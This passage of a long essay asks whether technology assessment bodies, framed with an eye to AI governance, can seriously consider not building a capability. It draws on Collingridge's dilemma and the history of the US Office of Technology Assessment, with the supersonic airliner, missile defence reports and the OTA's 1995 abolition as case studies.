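# Whether AI governance bodies can seriously consider not building a capability

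## What technology assessment is and what counts as considering refusal

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and of the choices open to decision-makers, usually before the technology comes into wide use. It took shape in the United States in the 1960s, and European parliaments began adopting it in the 1970s. Michael Decker and Miltos Ladikas (2004) use the example of a bridge in their introduction to a survey of the field for the Europäische Akademie, a German institute that studies the consequences of science. An engineer works out how to build the bridge, while an assessor first asks whether a bridge is needed at all or whether a ferry would do, and only then compares a suspension bridge with a drawbridge.

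On paper, refusal has been part of technology assessment from the start. Refusal here means a decision not to build, or not to deploy, a capability that someone could build or deploy. Several governments now have bodies that examine powerful AI systems, but it is unclear whether any of them could seriously conclude that nobody should build a given system. Assessors of aircraft, reactors and genetically modified crops faced the same difficulty decades earlier.

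### Parliamentary and constructive assessment

Members of the U.S. Congress in the 1960s felt "outmanned and outgunned" by the experts of the executive agencies, as Representative Chuck Mosher put it in the House debate of 1972. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) traces a decade of such complaints. They led to a study, the National Academy of Sciences' *Technology* (1969), and then to the founding law of technology assessment, *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*. The act set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a congressional agency that Congress closed in 1995. The office's basic function was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applying technology.

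The Act required the office to identify other technical methods of carrying out a programme, identify other programmes that would reach the same goal, and compare the effects of each. Its governing board could subpoena witnesses and papers. Congress would then use the results as "one factor" in its decisions. The Act gave the office no power to stop anything and did not tell it to work out the case for having no programme. The listed duties were written for a goal already chosen, but loosely enough that a determined assessor could have questioned it.

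Parliamentary technology assessment is done by or for a legislature, and much of it was modeled on the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). EPTA, the network of European parliamentary assessment bodies founded in 1990, had 14 full members in 2016. Some are parliamentary committees, some are units within a parliament's administration, and some are independent institutes with a standing mandate to advise. John Gibbons, who directed the OTA for more than a decade, held that assessors should describe what could be done and leave politicians to decide what should be done. Most EPTA members inherited this reticence to some degree.

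Constructive technology assessment brings developers and the people their work affects together during the design process, while the technology can still change. Schot and Rip, in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (1997), describe this as a shift from assessing impacts to broadening design, development and implementation. Developers can act on an objection they hear in the second month, but probably not on one they read in a report five years later. The arrangement is awkward for considering refusal, because someone has already decided to design something by the time there is a design process to join. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, adds that the method does not automatically aim at any substantive goal, such as sustainability, so presumably it does not automatically aim at stopping a technology either.

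### Five decisions that pass for one

People who oppose a technology often say they want to "stop" it, which can mean at least five things.

They may want nobody to research it. This is the earliest form of refusal and in one respect the easiest to enforce. Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that public agencies fund much research and attach conditions to the money, and that the researchers concerned often form a small community where everyone knows each other. The drawback is that nobody learns what the research would have shown, including whether the fear was justified.

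They may accept the research but want nobody to build a working product, such as an aircraft, a reactor or a trained AI model, or they may accept that the product exists but want nobody to deploy it. A drug regulator that rejects a finished medicine refuses deployment, but the medicine, its recipe and the factory still exist. For an AI model, training is building, and using the model, whether for customers or inside the company, is deployment.

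The distinction between building and deploying matters because a governance body can test a capability before refusing to deploy it, but must rely on forecasts, models and analogies when refusing to build it. That is a strong argument for waiting until the capability exists. By then, however, it can leak or be stolen, and a later government or chief executive need only approve its deployment. Those who funded it will also want to recover their money.

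The remaining two decisions, a moratorium and a stage gate, are pauses. A moratorium is a halt that ends either on a stated date or when a stated condition is met. A halt with an end date expires whether or not anybody has learned anything, so promoters of the technology need only wait. The effect of a halt with a condition depends on who judges the condition and whether anyone could meet it. An impossible condition makes the halt a ban, while a vague one largely leaves its length to the judge. In the early 1970s biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. Work resumed under tighter laboratory rules, which makes this a pause until a condition was met. A stage gate is a pause planned into a project from the outset. The project stops at a set point unless a named body finds that it meets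 set criteria.

### Collingridge's dilemma

All five decisions raise a timing problem. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, somebody has to know about them and somebody has to be able to change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time.

Collingridge's example was the motor car, which *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) discusses in some detail. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later, anyone could see the harms, but so many other things had come to depend on the car that changing it meant changing them too. In Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent,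 control has become costly and slow". He called this later condition entrenchment. The more common term is lock-in, the state in which money, jobs, infrastructure or the technology's spread have made refusal very difficult or impossible.

Lock-in limits refusal more than it limits regulation, because a technology already in wide use can still be regulated, but it is too late to decide not to build it. Parson counts much of environmental law as successful late regulation, such as requiring cleaner exhausts when millions of dirty cars were already on the road.

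Collingridge had little hope that forecasting would improve. He reasoned that because people will make mistakes, they should choose decisions that are "corrigible", meaning that those who made them can find out quickly and cheaply if they were wrong, and then undo the damage quickly and cheaply. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he recommended keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few enormous ones, and low fixed costs to high ones. He distrusted any technology that combined a long lead time, a large unit size, a heavy demand for capital and a need for its own special infrastructure, a description he thought fitted nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. He even said that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps. This is an unusual rule for refusing a technology because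 it is based on the technology's structure and requires no forecast of its harms.

An obvious objection is that correctability costs money, and how much to spend on it depends on how bad the mistakes will be and how often they will happen, which Collingridge himself says nobody knows early on. Croy points out that a manufacturer in 1908 could hardly have budgeted for monitoring a form of pollution that nobody had yet noticed. He more modestly proposes keeping some correctable options among those under development and accepting that predictability is a matter of degree. The electric car was in some sense a new technology in 1990, but its effects were far easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908.

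Irreversible mistakes are a more serious problem, because correcting as one goes assumes a second try. Parson makes the same proviso about environmental law, where catching up late works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change permanently. Collingridge's rule against big steps covers some of these cases, but not all. A laboratory experiment on a dangerous virus is small and quick, needs little capital, and passes every one of his tests, but the virus might escape. Somebody who refuses that experiment has to judge beforehand that the mistake would be permanent, which is the sort of forecast Collingridge had given up on.

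Parson describes three such episodes: the recombinant DNA experiments, later attempts to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders that a few physicists feared might set off a runaway reaction. In each case, experts disagreed about whether the danger was real. The recombinant DNA experiments and the colliders went ahead after review, and no catastrophe followed. Parson acknowledges that this proves little. The reviews may have been sound, or they may have been closer to a formality and the outcome lucky.

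Even so, the dilemma is less severe than its strongest wording suggests. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists already know what is in the exhaust. Parson finds that control has gone worst where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people used the technology, and where the technology was too loosely defined to specify in law. He puts artificial intelligence in the last group.

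### The case against assessors who say no

The Academy's 1969 study panel, led by the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks, considered giving an assessment body the power to forbid technologies and firmly rejected the idea. In the chapter *Approaches and Recommendations*, the panel wanted a body with authority "to study and to recommend but not to act", able "neither to sponsor nor to prevent". It expected that an agency with a general veto would be unable to resist political pressure, become corrupt and collapse. Even if that didn't happen, the agency would lose its impartiality, which was its one real asset. The panel also objected in principle to giving even an incorruptible agency this power, because choosing between technologies means choosing between people's interests and values. It thought those choices belonged to elected politicians and to regulators with narrow public mandates.

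The argument also holds that assessors do more good by improving technologies than by opposing them. They need companies to talk to them, and companies will not talk to a body that treats them as suspects. Difficulties are also easier to foresee than the inventions that will overcome them, so an assessor who trusts foresight too much will reject technologies that would have worked out. The panel expected good assessment to change the quality of innovation and leave the quantity about the same, although one member, Morris Tanenbaum of the manufacturer Western Electric, did not fully agree. The panel also did not think any office could direct all decisions about technology. In one member's words, these decisions "are made by millions of people at millions of moments", including by buyers and investors who turn technologies down every day without a committee.

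The argument about vetoes is good, but it applies only to vetoes. The panel wanted study, which includes working out what would be lost by refusing a technology and what would take its place. It even wanted assessors to prioritize issues where the consequences might be irreversible or a large commitment of resources was close. The appeal to markets has less force when the harm falls on people who are not party to the sale. According to Parson, benefits usually come soon and go to identifiable owners, while harms come late and fall on everyone. The worry about cooperation is harder to dismiss, because engineers may stop sharing information with an assessor known for recommending cancellation, leaving it less informed than a friendlier body would be.

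### Five questions

A governance body can examine refusal properly and still support building the capability, while a body that objects to everything by reflex has not seriously considered refusal. Five questions are more useful than the body's final decision for judging whether it did.

To consider refusal, a body must be allowed to ask whether to build at all, and its terms of reference can decide this before work begins. The US framework for regulating biotechnology, adopted in 1986, fails this test. It directed agencies to focus on the risks of particular products and, as Lin (2011) observes in *Technology Assessment 2.0*, did not require anyone to consider systematically whether genetically modified organisms were desirable for society overall. One of its main purposes was to spare a young industry from uncertainty.

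*Was refusal worked out as fully as building?* Many reports list "do nothing" among the options but use it only as a baseline for measuring the benefits of the others, and nobody designs it or argues for it. Doing without a power station means finding the electricity elsewhere or using less, and either plan takes as much working out as the station does. Collingridge described how this neglect can reinforce itself in what he called the hedging circle. Planners forecast demand generously to be safe, and count only a shortage as an error. They build to match the forecast, and consumers then use the added supply, which seems to confirm the forecast. Inside that circle, not building always looks reckless. A ministry that costs four reactor designs in detail but gives one paragraph to having none fails this test, however balanced its list of options looks.

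*Did the decision come before lock-in?* Stirling (2014) complains that official appraisals often ask only whether risks are "tolerable", and ask it too late for significant change. An inquiry that opens when the plant is nine-tenths complete fails this test, however brilliant its members or broad its terms of reference. Collingridge's dilemma is that a body can also start too early to have much evidence, so meeting this test tends to make the next one harder to meet.

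*Was the body independent of the promoters and well informed?* The people who know most about a new technology are usually the ones building it. Senator Edward Bartlett told Congress in 1963 that its committees too often took expert advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program", and who would spend the money once Congress approved it. Such committees fail this criterion because they are not independent, and a disinterested panel also fails if it cannot get the test data. Relying on a single authority is also risky. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading expert on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

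*Could someone act on a "no" and keep to it?* This need not be the assessor. The OTA could not stop a programme, but it reported to a legislature that could cut off the programme's money. If a national panel advised against home gene editing once kits were on sale for about $200 (Parson's figure), nobody it reported to could do much about it. Keeping to a "no" is a separate difficulty, because the refusal has to outlast elections, budgets and rivals who go ahead. Collingridge counted competition between firms or states among the things that make changing course so hard, because once everyone is racing to build the best version, hardly anyone is still looking at the alternatives.

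## The supersonic airliner and missile defence before Congress

The United States started its supersonic airliner programme because of rivalry with other states. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union began designing the Tu-144 soon afterwards. In June 1963 President Kennedy committed federal money to an American supersonic transport (SST). Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Congress had no assessment office at the time, so the case gives some idea of what a legislature can refuse without one.

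### A refusal to build

The government chose Boeing's design at the end of 1966. Boeing had proposed a wing that would swing back in flight, but it proved too heavy and complex, so the company had to start again with a fixed wing. Airlines ordered 122 aircraft, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history. Each would carry about 300 passengers at 1,800 miles an hour.

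Taxpayers were covering most of the development cost, which kept rising. The SST would also produce a sonic boom, because an aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people all along its route hear as a loud bang. If governments banned the boom over land, the SST could fly at full speed only over oceans, and airlines would need fewer of them.

Some scientists also feared that SSTs would damage the upper atmosphere. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told a House committee in March 1971 that water vapour from a fleet of SSTs would thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer. Later that year the chemist Harold Johnston argued that the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were the greater danger. Congress had already voted on the aircraft by then, after hearing a warning that identified the right layer of the atmosphere but probably the wrong chemical.

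In 1969 a panel led by Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, advised the White House to end government support for the SST prototypes. The Nixon administration kept the report from Congress and released it only after a lawsuit, in August 1971, five months after the decisive votes. Garwin testified against the SST in 1970 using public information, and told Congress that one taking off would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets.

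After the House narrowly approved more money in May 1970, President Nixon repeated a pledge, in *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, that the SST would not go into production until "all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied". This was a conditional moratorium on production, and work on the two prototypes would continue. The administration, which was also the programme's chief promoter, would presumably have judged whether the condition was met. The Senate was not reassured and cut all the funds in December. The two chambers then compromised by funding the work until the end of March 1971.

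On 18 March the House reversed itself and voted against further money, by 218 to 204 and then by 215 to 204 on a roll call, as N.Z.P.A.-Reuter reported in *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring $134 million for the prototypes. The League of Conservation Voters used that vote to rate senators on the environment in *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971). The administration tried to revive the project in May, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37, according to *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper.

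The government had by then invested about $864 million over seven years, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*, and the cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs. Even so, the project was not yet locked in, because it depended mainly on government money that Congress had to approve every year, and no prototype had flown. Congress also kept to its refusal although rivals went ahead. Concorde entered service in 1976, but only 14 flew for airlines. If it had sold well, Congress would probably have found it harder to keep refusing.

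### How Congress got its own experts

Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, places the origins of the OTA in the disputes over the supersonic airliner and an early missile defence system. Members of Congress had complained about the executive's experts before then. In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said that members had to take a great deal "on faith", and his Republican colleague James Fulton added that they could not get a scientific judgement from the Bureau of the Budget either.

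Miller's committee set up a subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, to find out what advice Congress needed. Its staff reported in 1964 that Congress should make better use of the advisers it already had. Daddario then became more interested in the side effects of technology, especially on the environment, and in 1970 he introduced a bill to create an assessment office, the OTA. He told the House that, with technology, people had to learn "how and when to apply it; how and when not to apply it". He thus had in mind that not using a technology was at least one possible answer.

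Critics attacked that half of the idea. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told the subcommittee that nobody could trace all the effects of a technology, even past ones, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Others called the plan "technology arrestment". Daddario protested that he did not intend to regulate every new gadget, and he and his allies began to describe the office mainly as a source of information. When the bill reached the House floor in 1972, Delbert Latta of Ohio objected that the committee had called the office's board a "policymaking body". John Davis, who had taken over the bill, agreed at once that the words were a poor choice, and to get the office approved, the sponsors promised that it would make no policy.

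The office that opened under these terms was closely tied to Congress. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the office's procedures. A congressional committee, the board or the director could ask for a full report. The board had to approve each report before work began and again before publication. A report took one to two years and cost about $500,000 on average. Individual members could ask only for lesser products, such as briefings and background papers. The staff also suggested studies to committees, which then formally requested them.

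For each major report, the office appointed a panel of 12 to 20 outsiders who were supposed to disagree with one another, often including people from the industry concerned and its opponents. The panel criticised drafts, usually at three meetings, but did not have to endorse the result. As many as 100 other reviewers might also read the report. The final version gave Congress options but no recommendation.

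An even split between the parties made the office's criticism more believable, because neither party could order it alone. But the office also needed a programme's supporters to at least tolerate its work. Kunkle thinks this tight control turned a potential independent early-warning body into an agency that answered requests. Such an agency can still study the option of not building something, provided someone in Congress asks it to.

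### A background paper and a demand to withdraw it

Missile defence tested the arrangement. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The following year the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars, to study lasers, particle beams and other weapons that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight.

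The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed not to deploy nationwide missile defences. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country one small, fixed, land-based site and prohibited developing or testing space-based weapons. The United States built its permitted site and shut it down in 1976 because it did too little for its cost. Supporters of the SDI therefore wanted to reopen an existing decision against building, whereas opponents of the SST had needed to obtain one.

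The OTA commissioned Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former OTA employee, to examine defences in space because it expected a request. In November 1983, two senators asked for his findings ahead of a hearing. The OTA released his background paper, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, in April 1984. Carter, who became Secretary of Defense decades later, judged the prospect of a near-perfect defence too remote to serve as "the basis of public expectation or national policy".

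On 4 June the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked the OTA to withdraw the paper, which the department said contained numerous errors and false conclusions. Gibbons, the OTA's director, sent it with the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and the former Pentagon official William Perry. All three praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it, and he took their advice.

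Warner argued that the reviewers, like Carter, were unsympathetic to missile defence, and that Carter should never have had the job. He also thought the paper had given away secrets. By his account, an Army official told Carter and his OTA supervisor that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to two other offices, but they apparently never asked those offices for clearance. Senator Orrin Hatch, a member of the OTA's board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. The FBI declined to open an inquiry without a request from the board or an agency involved. The Pentagon was reluctant to make that request because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages publicly.

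Warner's complaint about procedure is much stronger than his complaint about the science. The paper cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that Gibbons could spend without the board's approval, and the board never approved the text. Politicians and journalists nevertheless cited it as the OTA's verdict. On the science, Warner reports that three groups of experts had exhaustively listed the paper's faults, but he doesn't describe any of those faults. One of his proposed reforms would have let a report's advisory panel veto any part it found biased or inaccurate. Depending on how the panel voted, this could have let a programme's supporters or opponents suppress an unwelcome finding.

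### The 1985 report and the case for not deploying

The OTA's full study went through the board. One committee from each chamber had requested it. Its 21-member advisory panel included Carter, Garwin, managers from Lockheed, Rockwell and Martin Marietta, and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had signed one of the attacks on Carter's paper. Warner still counted about four opponents of the SDI for every sympathiser.

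Before examining whether the United States could build missile defences, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) asked why the country would want them if it could have them, and how good they would have to be. Most arguments about the SDI at the time concerned whether the lasers would work, and an objection based only on that would no longer apply once they did.

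The staff proposed six criteria for a decision to deploy. Defences should be feasible and affordable, improve American nuclear strategy, give neither side a reason to strike first in a crisis, avoid setting off an arms race, and not damage relations with allies and other countries. The staff then imagined five levels of defence, from nothing beyond what the treaty allowed to a system that could stop almost everything, and assumed in each case that both superpowers had the same level.

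More defence was not always safer. At the lowest added level, each side could protect some of its land-based missiles, which might make a surprise attack less tempting. At the next level, it could protect either most of its missiles or many of its cities, but not both. A country that struck first might then destroy much of the other's arsenal and use its own defences against the weakened reply. Each government would know the other could make the same calculation, so waiting would look dangerous too. At the two highest levels, the risk fell again because a first strike would gain little. Countries that wanted those levels might still have to pass through the dangerous one.

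Putting the weapons on satellites raised a similar problem. If each side's satellites could destroy the other's, and nothing else could, each side would have a strong reason to fire first. These arguments against deployment would hold even if the defence worked as designed.

The staff concluded that the United States could not assure the survival of its population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent that. They added that the Reagan administration appeared to agree, since it was relying on negotiated cuts in missiles as well as on defences. They declined to estimate a total cost because nobody had designed a system, and said that those who called it affordable should supply the figures.

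Chapter 9 described five policies, one of which was to deploy no new missile defences. The staff gave this policy its own programme. The two governments would settle their disputes over the treaty and close its loopholes, ban the testing and deployment of anti-satellite and space-based weapons, and negotiate cuts in nuclear missiles. They might also ban missile flight tests. Research would continue at a modest level in case the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty.

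The staff also listed what had to be true for the policy to work. The risks of living with nuclear retaliation had to be lower than those of adding defences, inspectors had to be able to verify the agreements, modest research had to be enough to deter or answer a Soviet breach, and Moscow had to accept limits on the weapons that most threatened American missiles. Each assumption came with objections. Some critics, for example, thought American research had languished under the treaty because nobody expected to deploy the results.

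The OTA worked out non-deployment about as fully as deployment. Its staff gave non-deployment about three pages, compared with six for the administration's plan and two or fewer for each of the other policies, and analysed it in the same way. They did not estimate the cost of any of the five or work out what each would require year by year, so legislators could compare the reasoning behind the policies but not their costs.

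Research was another matter. Chapter 10 compared five programmes, and every one of them continued it.

| Research programme | What it would do | What would happen to the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Study advanced weapons as fast as technology allowed and decide in the 1990s whether to develop them | The United States would keep it until that decision |
| Early deployment | Deploy existing technology at once and improve it later | Most versions would abandon it |
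| Intermediate deployment | Prepare systems for the early to mid-1990s | The United States would renegotiate or abandon it |
| Funding-limited | Study advanced weapons more slowly, with no date for a decision | The United States would keep it |
| Combination | Study advanced weapons more slowly and keep older interceptor designs ready | The United States would keep it |

The Office of Technology Assessment explained that there was general agreement that the technologies deserved study. Most critics and supporters did agree, and they had decent reasons. The Soviet Union had its own research programme, and nobody could reliably verify a ban on laboratory work. Even so, agreement among the people in a debate is a weak reason to leave out the option of ending the research, and a page on that option would have shown what the country was buying with the programme. As a rough illustration, the staff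 thought the funding-limited programme might cost $1.5 to $2 billion a year, compared with the $3.7 billion the administration had requested for 1986.

The staff were more alert to what research might lead to. They warned that a growing programme creates a constituency that favours demonstrations after research and deployment after demonstrations. To prevent this, they wrote, there had to be a threshold that required "a positive decision—not merely the lack of a negative one". The treaty supplied the threshold, but Congress would also need criteria for crossing it, and should settle them soon, while the constituency was still small. The OTA was in effect asking for a stage gate, though it left open which body would judge whether the programme had met the criteria.

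### The 1988 report and the software

In a spending law for 1986, Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study whether the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was feasible, whether its defences could survive an attack, and whether anyone could write the software. It no longer asked whether the country should want missile defence. The resulting report, *SDI* (1988), contains the most famous judgement in the dispute, but it is much less useful than its predecessor on the question of refusing to build a capability.

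By then the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, wanted to deploy the system in three phases. The first would put hundreds of satellites into orbit, each with about ten small rockets, and thousands of interceptors on the ground. The OTA thought this possible between 1995 and 2000, but only on very optimistic assumptions. This first phase might stop anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a "modest fraction" of them. Particle beams to tell warheads from decoys might follow in 2000–2010, and powerful lasers in 2005–2015.

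The programme office responded to the low numbers with a method it called adaptive preferential defence. The OTA illustrated it with 2,000 warheads aimed at 1,000 targets, one at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defender has 1,000 perfect interceptors. If it fires them at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through, and about 312 targets survive, 250 of the lightly attacked ones and 62 of the others. If it protects the lightly attacked targets first, it saves all 500 with half its interceptors. The other half can stop all three warheads at 166 more, so 666 targets survive. The method more than doubles the number of surviving targets, but it depends on telling warheads from decoys, which nobody had shown the first phase could do. It also works for missile silos and command posts, where saving some is useful, but does little for people in cities left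 undefended.

The OTA then considered starting the first phase before anyone knew whether the later ones would work. It found three ways this could be rational. Congress might believe that engineers would solve the remaining problems later, believe that the Soviet Union would join in reducing missiles, or accept a temporary defence that would become less effective as Soviet missiles improved. The programme office was asking for a decision based on a "partial understanding" of the second phase. There would be considerable pressure to pay for the next set of satellites once the first was in orbit and losing its value.

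The satellites might not last even that long. Soviet rockets with nuclear warheads could threaten them, especially if launched in large numbers with decoys, and an attack during deployment might prevent the United States from completing the system. The programme office replied that it could protect the satellites adequately. But according to the OTA, the office had not seriously studied a future in which both superpowers had comparable weapons in space, the case that had looked so dangerous in 1985. Protection would also require the United States to control parts of space and keep Soviet craft out.

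On software, the staff judged that there was a "significant probability" that the system would suffer a "catastrophic failure" in its first real battle. They defined a catastrophic failure, arbitrarily by their own account, as a loss of at least 90 percent of performance. They reasoned from how other large programs had become dependable. The long-distance telephone network worked well because engineers had spent years correcting faults that appeared in daily use. A missile defence would not be used daily, and its first full test, probably its only one, would be a nuclear war against an enemy who had designed the attack to confuse it. Its requirements would also keep changing as Soviet weapons changed, and methods for writing reliable software were improving slowly.

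The programme office replied that it could manage the problems and test the software adequately, pointing out that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence system without complete tests. This is a fair point about testing in general, but the OTA answered that Aegis, air traffic control and the earlier missile defences differed too much from the proposed system to serve as models. The United States had written software only for defences that intercept warheads near their targets, and tracking and attacking warheads in mid-flight would probably make the program more complex than any in existence.

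Newspapers overstated the finding. The Los Angeles Times, in *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, reported that the system "likely" would fail. Gibbons and General James Abrahamson, who directed the SDI, then wrote a joint letter to the press saying that a significant probability is not the same as a likelihood. A Heritage Foundation paper, *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), went further and claimed that the OTA had really meant the chance of failure was remote. This was also wrong, because the staff had explained in the report that the phrase meant a probability "large enough to take seriously". They gave no number, so the phrase was easy to overstate or understate.

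The same Heritage paper argued that critics were holding missile defence to a standard that no other weapon had to meet. It said a system that stopped 30 percent of a massive attack, the minimum the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted from the first phase, would save millions of lives and make Soviet planners less sure of success. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who demands a perfect shield, but it does not address the OTA's worry that a system rated at 30 percent might stop almost nothing in a real attack. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, accused the office of setting out to discredit the SDI, and the quarrel made the OTA enemies who still remembered it when Congress closed the office in 1995.

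Readers could not fully check the OTA's reasoning on survivability, much as Congress had once heard from Garwin without seeing his report. The OTA had delivered a classified version in August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what it could publish. The programme office helped to revise the text, and both offices considered the revised version of the whole report free of secrets. Others in the Defense Department still refused to release the last three chapters, which dealt with ways of defeating and protecting the system. The OTA published those chapters' main conclusions, printed their tables of contents in place of the text, and complained in the preface that the decision "stifles rational public debate". It believed the withheld chapters told adversaries nothing new.

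### What Congress did with the programme

Congress kept paying for the SDI, but much less than the administration wanted. For 1986 it approved about $2.75 billion of the $3.7 billion requested, and made further cuts in the following years. The Pentagon had planned to spend about $33 billion in the first six years. By July 1988 it had spent $8 billion, according to the Heritage paper, which blamed Congress for delaying the full system.

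Congress came closest to a refusal over the ABM Treaty. From 1985 the administration argued that the treaty, properly read, allowed the testing of space-based weapons. In late 1987 Congress barred spending on tests that broke the traditional reading, which preserved the threshold that the OTA had described two years earlier. One option in the 1988 report was to return to the research programme that had existed before Reagan's speech, with no plan to deploy. Congress did not choose that option, and it did not approve the first phase either.

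The United States never deployed the first phase. In 1990 the Pentagon replaced the large satellites with a plan for small, independent interceptors, partly because the large ones were easy targets. The Soviet Union collapsed the following year. By then President George H. W. Bush had given up on stopping a full Soviet attack and aimed to stop small or accidental ones. In 1993 the Clinton administration moved most of the effort to defence against shorter-range missiles. Research continued throughout. The United States left the treaty in 2002. In January 2025, after a de facto moratorium that had lasted for decades without anyone deciding how it should end, President Trump ordered a national missile shield that was to include interceptors in orbit.

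It is hard to credit the OTA with much of this. Congress was already cutting the missile defence budget before the 1985 report came out, and the federal deficit was reason enough to trim a fast-growing programme. The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, published its own doubts about laser and particle-beam weapons in 1987. On the treaty, Senator Sam Nunn's legal analysis of the records of the original ratification debate probably had more influence than any technical study.

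The reports probably had some effect on the debate. The Heritage Foundation put the software finding first when it listed seven "myths" about the SDI in 1988, and the general in charge of the programme thought the coverage damaging enough to sign a letter with the OTA's director. Still, the SDI's opponents got only smaller budgets and a delay, even though they had far better analysis than the SST's opponents, who had won by a few votes without an office like the OTA and with a key report withheld.

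## Why Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment

In November 1994 the Republican Party won control of both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years. Its House candidates had campaigned on the Contract with America, a list of promises that included cutting House committee staff by a third. The new leaders had promised a smaller federal government and wanted to show that they would start with Congress itself, whose budget included the OTA.

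By then the office cost about $22 million a year, up from $2 million in 1974. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, but temporary workers and contractors seem to have brought the total to about 200, based on figures the Congressional Research Service collected. The office was by far the smallest of the four agencies that worked for Congress. The other three were the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes; the Congressional Budget Office, which estimated what bills would cost; and the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, which answered members' questions on any subject.

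### The votes of 1995

Ron Packard, a California Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that drafts Congress's own budget. His bill for 1996 included no money for the OTA. The full Appropriations Committee agreed, and wrote that if Congress had to keep any of the office's functions, the GAO or the Congressional Research Service could take them over.

Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had served on the OTA's board, proposed a smaller office inside the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican who supported him, gave the House the arithmetic: the plan would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million. On 21 June 1995 the House rejected it by 214 votes to 213, as BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported. Democrats protested so strongly about the conduct of the vote that the leadership pulled the whole bill from the floor.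 The Congressional Record (1995) shows the chair putting the question afresh the next day, and this time the plan passed by 220 to 204, according to the American Institute of Physics in AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). Democrats held only about 204 seats, so more than a dozen Republicans must have voted for it. (The Congressional Research Service later wrote that the amendment failed, but the Senate committee that dealt with the bill next described it as adopted.)

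House leaders were still promising to remove the office from the final version of the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee had another objection to Houghton's plan, that a merger would "substantially harm" the Congressional Research Service. On 20 July Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, tried to save the office's functions on the Senate floor. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) reports that senators set his amendment aside by 54 to 45, a result that five of them could have reversed by changing sides.

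A conference committee, in which members of both chambers settle a bill's final text, then had to choose between the House's plan to give the office $15 million and the Senate's plan to close it. The committee chose closure on 27 July, according to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. The final bill set aside about $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown, including severance pay, according to the Congressional Record for 6 September. The office closed on 29 September 1995. Its staff worked to the end, and in *In Memoriam*, his farewell to them, Houghton (1995) expected more than 30 reports to reach committees after the office closed.

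Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office. By law, the office still has its duties and its right to information from federal agencies, and its board still has subpoena power. To reopen it, Congress would need to fund it and appoint a board and an advisory council.

### Duplication, delay and bias

Packard mainly argued that the OTA duplicated other agencies' work. He told the House that several agencies were "doing very much the same thing", although he also praised the OTA's "invaluable service" and its professional staff. The complaint dated back to at least 1979, when Senator Jim Sasser, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on Congress's budget, said that colleagues kept telling him the office repeated other agencies' studies, and that this made him doubt the need for it.

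Other agencies were slow to replace the OTA's work after it closed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had already been duplicating much of it. Congress at first requested more studies from the National Academies, the country's chartered scientific advisers, but soon returned to its earlier level of use. The GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after the closure, and had produced 16 by 2019. By Houghton's count, the OTA had published up to 55 reports in a single year, though many were short, so comparing the counts somewhat overstates the difference.

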